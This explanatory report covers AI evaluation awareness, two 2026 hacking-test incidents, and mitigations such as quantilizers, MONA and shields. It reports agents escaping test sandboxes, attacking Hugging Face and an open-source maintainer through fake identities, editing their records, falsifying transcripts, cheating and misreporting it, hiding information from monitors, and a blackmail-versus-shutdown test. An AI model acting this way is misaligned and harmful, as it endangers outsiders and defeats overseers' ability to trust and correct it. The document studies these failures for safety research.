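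Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Suppose an agent recognises a share a of its tests. It misbehaves at rate u in the tests it recognises and at rate v in the others, and in real use it also misbehaves at rate v. The testers will then measure

au + (1 − a)v

If an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of real jobs and 1 percent of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in the 90 percent of tests it does recognise, the tests will show a rate of 0.1 percent. Running more of the same tests would make that figure more precise but no closer to the real rate. Tests can also overstate the rate. The agent might misbehave in 5 percent of the tests it recognises because it believes nothing in them is real, and the measured rate would then be 4.6 percent. Recognising tests causes no error if the agent behaves the same way in them as in real jobs.

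### Whether models recognise tests

Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, so the simplest way to measure this suspicion is to count such remarks. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, checked this measure against six models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it.

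They then tried to use the score to separate real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the score ranked one random prompt of each kind in the right order more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to the honesty questions contained no sign that it recognized a test, and the score barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention one.

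The score is rough, and may partly reflect that benchmark questions also differ from chat in style and topic. Even so, a model's silence is probably poor evidence that it has noticed nothing. In two models with public earlier versions, the distinction was already present before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, though that training sharpened it. Heidari and colleagues also cite 2025 research in which awareness seemed to grow with model size.

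Some tests are much easier to recognise than others. OpenAI's model, for example, could barely distinguish the company's replayed conversations from real ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lets evaluators measure how detectable their own tests are. The problem already affects decisions. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often referred to being tested.

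Measuring how awareness changes behaviour is harder, because researchers have to change only how the model represents its situation. One technique, steering, adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the "evaluator" side, remarks about being tested became more common. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on similar work by Anthropic on its Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

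### A hacking test that reached strangers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests how well new models can hack. In July 2026 it asked agents based on seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. They also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. They didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended, needed this instruction.

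In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

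Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Those were nine of the ten runs with misbehavior. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't misbehave in any of their 44 combined runs. But even if those five shared one failure rate, it could still be as high as about 7 percent by the rule of three. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

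In a number of runs, the testers had also given the agent a faulty prompt, which led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but some agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI also cautions that it saw few events, under conditions that ordinary users never get, and cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

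### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The other incident that month involved ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it got in. OpenAI assumed that its agents could not reach the internet or one another. It ran them with reduced safeguards, again to measure their full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

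The agents got around both restrictions through an internal server that supplied them with software. In less than a week, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

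OpenAI says that attempts to look up answers were a primary cause of the agents' attack on Hugging Face, but METR found that the agents broke into the company's computers mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents recognised that they were in a test, and within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to compute the flags. However, they had read the benchmark's published paper and expected the scorer to also check how they had got in. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

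Impossible tasks were a major factor here too. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the specified way. An agent given an impossible task could either fail or cheat, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up.

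### Whether the tests worked

UK AISI considers its own incident partly a success, because it exists to uncover such behaviour before more capable models are widely used. It stopped every run within an hour of the first alert. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, so the tests revealed a tendency that less probing questions might have missed.

On the other reading, the tests were unsafe deployments. The maintainer who received the malicious code had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and for them the agent was already in use. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but had mistakenly connected it to the open internet, so an agent that believed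 them was wrong about who could get hurt.

Both readings are right, but the tests deserve less credit for the discovery than the first reading suggests. They measured hacking skill, and nobody designed them to detect attacks on outsiders. UK AISI learned of the behaviour from general security monitoring, three days after it began. OpenAI did worse. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what this meant. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July.

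The incidents also don't show what the public versions of these models would do. METR thinks the filters missing from the tested versions would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions against Hugging Face. But a developer that tests a model without filters needs some other barrier, and in both incidents that barrier was partly an assumption about how the agents would behave.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is clearly right, but cutting an agent off from the real internet makes a test less convincing, so the agent may more easily recognise that it is being tested. Testers then have to imitate the outside world well enough to keep their evidence useful.

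### Asking the agent what it did

The easiest way to find out whether an agent cheated is to ask it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried this with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on other hacking tests. It defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit, through an action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly against its rules. Another model acted as a monitor, reading each run's reasoning and actions and flagging cheating. The researchers refined the monitor to reduce false alarms, but it may still miss cases, so they treat their counts as lower bounds.

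All five models named in the study, from GPT-5.4 to Claude Mythos Preview, tried to cheat in some runs. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the test software for the answer. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had tried, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed. They may have honestly misunderstood, but their answers would still mislead a tester who relied on them.

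More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. UK AISI infers that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. If so, a developer can't predict how much a new model will cheat from its ability alone. The institute also says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no undetected cheating. Its manual review of the records is a good reason to trust the results, but it could hardly know about cheating that the review missed.

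Asking beforehand works no better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned to the run in which the agent had tried to plant malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers could edit what the agent "remembered". They did the following:

1. They took a summary from just before the agent submitted the code.
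2. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model carry on from the edited summary, with another model inventing the replies of its tools so that nothing reached the real internet.
4. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within scope and whether it would harm a real person.

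After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 edits it attacked every time. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

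These follow-up runs were simulated, so a model that attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated was right, if only by accident. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but its reasoning more often raised the possibility that its alignment was being evaluated. Models that reason this way generally don't attack, so the researchers think this may explain part of its improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

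The word "awareness" therefore covers two judgments with opposite effects. A model that concludes the people around it are simulated has an excuse to attack them, while a model that concludes someone is grading its conduct tends to behave well.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can have another model monitor it. This would have helped at OpenAI, where one agent wrote during the attack that it was "potentially outside intended scope". Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's judgment that its current monitor, which wasn't running on those tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

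A model's written reasoning can leave out a bad action or justify it. In UK AISI's cheating study, models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step where it cheated, because it controls how much reasoning it writes. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. In the attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues studied, between 11 and 57 percent of runs, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

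Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were ordinary mistakes, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning". It can also mislead a monitor, because the monitor reads the agent's justification along with its action. For this reason, Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's part in one of the company's earlier incidents.

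An agent can also interfere with the record of its actions. OpenAI's agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they researched ways to falsify them. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were partly falsified. All the cases it found were small trials that were easy to spot, but it could not rule out better falsifications, which would be harder to detect. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their written reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train its models on what that reasoning contains.

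METR's investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. One summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the agents were lying, but doubts it would have noticed if they had been.

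If an agent admits to misbehavior in its written reasoning, that is strong evidence, because it has little reason to invent an admission. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence of good behavior, particularly if the agent can act without writing anything down.

### Better behaviour or better concealment

METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, and warned that a cleaner successor might only have learned to hide it. A small calculation shows why a clean test can't settle the matter. Suppose a developer considers three possibilities for a new model before testing it:

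| The new model | Before the test | Chance of a clean test | After a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still cheats openly | 60% | 5% | 7% |
| Has stopped cheating | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| Cheats but conceals it | 10% | 100% | 23% |

The clean test is good news overall, because the model has probably stopped cheating. But the probability that it is hiding its cheating has also more than doubled. Good behaviour is still three times as likely as hidden cheating, as it was before the test, because both would produce a clean result. A longer test of the same kind would rule out open cheating but leave that ratio unchanged.

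The starting figures are invented, and a developer with good reason to think concealment very unlikely could start with a probability far below 10 percent. Concealment was a real possibility for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

To separate the two explanations, the developer needs evidence that would look different depending on which one is true. The training history can provide some. If a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat, the model could have learned either to stop cheating or to stop writing about it. METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids such training. An outside tester who sees only the finished model can't check whether it was trained this way.

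### Reading a model's internals

The other possible source of evidence is the model's activations. An agent can choose what to write in a report, but it has much less obvious control over the activations that produce it. The need for this evidence is also growing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

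Current tools read several things. A probe, like the one Heidari and colleagues used, gives a single score for one chosen distinction, so someone has to think of the distinction first. The method that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe lists the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. A third tool turns activations into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how it works:

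1. Researchers take an activation from a frozen copy of the model.
2. A second copy, the verbaliser, turns the activation into a passage of text.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to recover the original activation.
4. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction.

The idea is that if an activation can be rebuilt from a text, the text must contain most of the activation's information. Anthropic applied the tool to a test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In runs where Claude chose not to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, the tool's text still included phrases such as "This feels like a constructed scenario". In a test of destructive actions while coding, signs that Claude thought it was being tested appeared 16 percent of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26 percent for a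 popular coding benchmark and less than 1 percent for real conversations. These results support the suspicion that Claude behaved well in the blackmail test partly because it noticed the test, though they don't show that it would have blackmailed anyone otherwise.

The sentences can also be false. Anthropic found that they sometimes mention details that aren't in the conversation. Researchers can catch those errors by checking the conversation, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. The training rewards text for helping the reconstructor, not directly for being true. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes too much computation to run over the whole of a long transcript, because it writes hundreds of words or word pieces for every activation it reads.

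Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its original aim of completely explaining how a network works, towards building tools that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult. The team has had more success translating activations into text, and some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models now rely on tools that do this. The team still doesn't think these tools are reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

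Nobody seems to have used such tools on the Hugging Face attack. Henry searched the reports by METR and OpenAI and found no mention of activations or interpretability. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so METR could not even question it.

An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much auditing a model's internals helps. Researchers trained a small model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and had an automated auditor look for the motive. The auditor found it 12 to 15 percent of the time with the text tool for reading the model's internals, and less than 3 percent of the time without that tool, even when it had other ways of reading them.

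That is a large improvement, but an audit that finds nothing is still weak evidence of good behaviour. Leaving open cheating aside, the developer who considered good behaviour three times as likely as concealment would give concealment a probability of 25 percent. If the audit exposes 15 percent of concealing models and never flags an honest one, a clean result lowers that probability only to 22 percent. A positive result is more useful because it gives people something to check. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool's text indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection, and the researchers could compare that with what it had done.

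## Limiting novelty to keep behaviour predictable

Tests and audits look for bad strategies after an agent has learned them. Developers can also keep an agent close to strategies that people already understand, so that there is less to look for. A simple argument suggests that this would defeat the point of having the agent:

1. An agent's advantage over people lies in strategies that they would not find.
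2. If people can predict an agent's behaviour, it must be using strategies that they could have found.
3. So making the agent predictable costs it its advantage.

The first premise is true of Go and research mathematics, but much of what people want from agents is ordinary work done faster and more cheaply. In *MONA*, a blog post about a training method from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out that an agent limited to strategies that make sense to people could still work at a speed and scale people can't match.

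The second premise is weaker, because judging a strategy can be much easier than inventing it. The warehouse robot's makers never thought of the canteen, but if the robot had shown them its route before setting off, they could have asked within seconds whether anyone was eating there. An agent that must submit its plans in advance can therefore be predictable to people who could not have come up with those plans.

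This doesn't work for every task. In a comment on the *MONA* post, one reader divided tasks into those where a good idea is obvious once proposed, those where judging an idea is hard but still easier than coming up with it, and those where judging it is harder. Move 37 was at least close to the last group, since a panel of professionals would probably have rejected it beforehand. An explanation from the agent might have changed their minds, but an agent that can explain a good plan may also be able to persuade people to approve a bad one.

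Keeping an agent's behaviour predictable therefore rules out only the good strategies that people can't recognise as good in advance, even with help. That loss may be small for an agent that books travel but large for one that designs drugs.

### Choosing from the best of what people do

Suppose a warehouse has records of the routes human drivers took. A robot that always picks the fastest possible route may do something no driver would consider, while one that copies a random driver will be no better than average. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do and how likely each one is. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the best fraction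 q. With q at 0.01, the robot would choose at random among the fastest 1 percent of the drivers' routes.

Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest until their probabilities again add up to 1. Since the rest made up a fraction q of the total, the scaling factor is 1/q, and for every action

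Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying each action's harm by its probability and adding up gives the expected harm:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm under the trusted distribution, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If the drivers cause an average of 2 pence of damage per delivery, a robot with q = 0.01 causes an average of at most £2 per delivery.

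This result is attractive because nobody has to know what c is. The bound covers blocked fire exits even if nobody has thought of them, provided that the drivers seldom blocked them. Taylor also proved that if all we know about the hidden harm is its average under the trusted distribution, no other method that multiplies probabilities by at most 1/q can guarantee a better result. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem.

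But a factor of 100 can make rare behaviour common. If drivers cut through the canteen at lunchtime on one delivery in 1,000, and that is the fastest route, the robot will do it on one delivery in ten. If drivers do it on one delivery in 100, the robot will do it every time, because the bound does not limit it at all. The risk also grows with the number of decisions. If people make some disastrous choice once in a million decisions, the quantilizer may make it once in 10,000, so an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day could average one disaster a day.

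The bound is weaker still for harm that takes several steps. If the agent quantilizes each of five steps separately, a particular series of five actions can become 100⁵, or ten billion, times as likely as it was among people. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Developers can instead apply the method once, to whole plans, which brings the factor back to 100. They then need a trusted distribution of whole plans, and the best 1 percent of those may be only a little better than what people usually do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers an efficient way to choose a whole policy, but it covers only problems that have a finite number of situations and in which the hidden harm is a penalty within the reward.

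The derivation also fails if c can be negative, which means that an action does some good that the ranking ignores. For example, drivers on a slow route might pass a valve that often leaks and report the leaks. A robot that ranks routes by speed would drop that route, and the leaks would go unreported. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be arbitrarily large, quantilizers have no guarantee, and only plain imitation of the demonstrators has one.

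Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited this difference in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game. The theory provided a guarantee only for pinball, where the quantilizers learned from just 380 recorded games and only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

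Language-model developers already use a similar method called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers, and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n, so selection raises its probability by at most a factor of n, and the bound on harm holds with n in place of 1/q. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that this method returns only answers the model could have produced anyway, and that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's original probability and the number of draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that selecting harder on an imperfect score, for example by drawing more answers, can first raise the true quality of the chosen answers and then lower it.

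A quantilizer's limit on harm also limits how often it can play rare good moves, such as AlphaGo's move 37. A human had about a one in 10,000 chance of playing that move, so a quantilizer based on human moves, with q at 0.01, would play it at most once in 100 tries. To play it every time, the quantilizer would need q at one in 10,000, which would raise the limit on expected harm to 10,000 times the human level. Any change that makes a rare good move more likely loosens the limit on rare bad moves by the same factor. The original dilemma applies in full here, because a quantilizer relies on how often people do something and makes no use of their ability to recognise a good idea.

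### Rewarding one step at a time

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, does use that ability. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, the research paper behind the blog post, designed it against cheating that takes several steps, where at least two steps are needed and neither is enough alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end makes the earlier steps that led to it more likely, which is how the noughts-and-crosses program learned to set traps. MONA removes this link:

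1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a reply or running a command.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, scores how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to that score and any immediate reward.
4. Rewards from later steps have no effect on it.

If r is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and A is the overseer's approval, ordinary training looks for the action with the highest

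r(s, a) + expected later rewards

and MONA for the action with the highest

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer. In an interview with a co-author of the MONA paper, the host of AXRP (2025), an AI safety podcast, compared reward tampering to an investment, since the agent has to do some work now to get a reward later. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't count, and the overseer has no reason to approve of the work.

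Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments where they expected ordinary training to produce cheating. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests, and code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

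The second environment involved invented loan applications. The agent first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored almost perfectly, which should have been impossible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the information in its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same margin "needs careful consideration". The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality,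 and it scored about 70 percent.

The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that in one run the researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the agent earned a bonus for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in the same way. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly.

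The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. Agents trained with a long enough planning horizon learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, partially replicated this experiment by rerunning its simplest version and checking the published results for neural-network agents. In those results, the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of games, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. The MONA result relied on a perfect overseer, which nobody has outside a toy problem. When Heath replaced it with an overseer that had learned from examples, the best agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9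 percent of games. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work, and points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore only weak evidence for or against MONA with a realistic overseer.

The approval must not depend on the actual outcome. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and its result was used as the approval score. The agent went back to hiding hints about nationality in its summaries, because they helped the frozen copy. A prediction market would have the same problem, since traders could learn to expect a high score from a summary without asking why it scored well.

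### What MONA gives up

In the loan environment, the MONA agent earned about 30 percentage points less reward than the ordinary agent, which had gained those points by using information it was supposed to ignore. The ordinary agent's extra reward for passing easy tests was worth just as little. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how much MONA would reduce performance on tasks where a surprising plan would be a good one. A reader of the blog post asked for results on tasks the team had not chosen for being easy to cheat on. The team agreed these would be useful but said its core members had moved on to other work.

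In theory, how much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score perfectly reflected an action's future value, MONA would find the best possible policy. If the score reflects how well a given expert would do after the action, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Real overseers are imperfect, and Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" for MONA to learn, because people didn't see where the move would lead.

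How much oversight limits novelty also depends on what the overseer is asked. In the strictest version, the overseer judges whether they could complete the task after this step, which limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out. In a looser version, the overseer judges only whether the step looks useful, assuming that the agent will carry on from there. Farquhar and colleagues expect the looser version to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. It allows plans that people would not have invented, so the second premise of the dilemma doesn't hold for it.

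MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, an agent could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent. The agent also still gains by impressing the overseer, and one reader worried that it would learn actions that look good but achieve nothing. A member of the team replied that a weak agent booking a restaurant might sometimes click on the wrong link, but that the overseer could see the history and would approve of going back. That answer is reasonable for restaurants but less convincing for research, where the overseer might not notice a wrong turn for weeks.

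MONA also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't cheat over several steps. It removes a reason to learn such plans, but a series of steps that each look good might still add up to cheating. An agent may also plan towards a goal it picked up from other training. In their 2025 paper, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited and better monitoring would be enough. That advice looks weaker after the two hacking incidents of July 2026, although nobody has shown that MONA can train an agent able to compete with those involved.

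### Blocking only the dangerous actions

A *shield* is a separate, checked component that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions while the agent runs. The agent can use any strategy that keeps it inside a *safe set* of situations. Each situation in the set must be harmless and must offer at least one action that is certain to keep the agent in the set.

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving towards a shelf and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/4 metres to stop, so the safe set contains every combination of speed v and distance d for which

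d ≥ v²/4

At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 1 metre to stop. The shield checks the agent's proposed actions ten times a second. If the agent proposes to speed up to 2.1 metres per second, the robot will cover about 0.2 metres in the next tenth of a second and then need 1.1 metres to stop, or 1.3 metres in all. If the shelf is 1.4 metres away, the shield allows the action. If it is 1.2 metres away, the shield hands control to a *backup controller*, a simple program that in this case only brakes. The robot then stops 0.2 metres from the shelf.

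The proof that this works covers the braking rule, the shield and the backup controller, but not the agent's neural network. All three are simple enough to check with the methods used for other small systems. The guarantee then holds for any policy, including one that changes after release, as long as the world model is right about the brakes. The agent still has plenty of room to find novel strategies, as AlphaGo did within the rules of Go.

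In a world with a finite number of situations, a computer can work out the safe set by elimination. It starts with every situation that isn't forbidden and removes any from which every available action might lead outside the set. Those removals may leave other situations with no action that is sure to stay inside, so it repeats the check until there is nothing left to remove. But the number of situations grows very quickly with each moving thing added. A robot on a floor of 20 by 20 squares has 400 possible positions. With four workers on the same floor, there are 400⁵ combinations, or about ten trillion, not counting speeds or boxes.

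This is one reason researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in settings with a limited number of distinct situations, as Marzari and colleagues report in their survey. Where the physics is simple, engineers can cover infinitely many situations with a formula like the one for braking, or with a barrier function. Where they don't know a formula, they can train a network to represent the safe set, but Marzari and colleagues conclude that this shifts the burden of verification without removing it.

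A backup controller also needs something safe to do. The robot can brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to be able to fly and land the plane. An agent halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system might do more damage by stopping than by carrying on. For such a task, the shield would have to make sure at every step that the backup could still finish the job or undo it.

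Software agents make this difficult. A shield can turn every deletion into a move to a recycle bin, so that the backup can restore the files, but the backup can't recall an email that a customer has already read. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that engineers might define a safe envelope for an agent that controls data-centre equipment and leave it free inside that envelope. They doubt this would work for agents in the wider world, because there are usually very many ways to bring about the same result. An agent that can't delete a file might overwrite it, change the settings of the program that backs it up, or ask a colleague to tidy the folder.

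A shield also blocks some strategies that would have been safe. If engineers aren't sure how well the brakes work on a wet floor, they have to assume the worst, so the robot keeps a longer distance on dry floors too. An agent trained with the shield switched on may also come to depend on it. If driving at the shelf and letting the backup system brake saves time, the robot may do so on every delivery, and even a small error in the assumed braking distance would matter thousands of times a day.

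### Teaching people the strategy

Quantilizers and MONA both hold the agent to what people already understand. Developers can also try to improve people's understanding, so that the agent can keep a strategy that is no longer novel to them. The best evidence that this is possible comes from AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

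Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers compared the preferred line with lines that it had considered and rejected. They looked for a list of numbers v, a direction in the network's activations, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line, z⁻ for those along a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Among the directions that met this condition, the method favoured those that used few of the network's numbers. Each one was a candidate for a concept, something present in the line AlphaZero chose and weaker in the lines it didn't.

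Most such directions would be useless to a human player, so the researchers applied two filters. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training another chess network on positions that illustrated it and checking whether that network got better at similar positions. They tested whether it was new by comparing AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on games by human grandmasters, and kept concepts that depended on information found only in AlphaZero's games.

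The grandmasters then worked through three stages. They solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The percentages given earlier from *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 version of the study, correspond to these scores:

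| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is a considerable improvement for people who were already among the best in the world, but there was no comparison group, so the new puzzles may simply have been easier. The 2025 version describes the result slightly more cautiously than the first, as suggesting an improvement.

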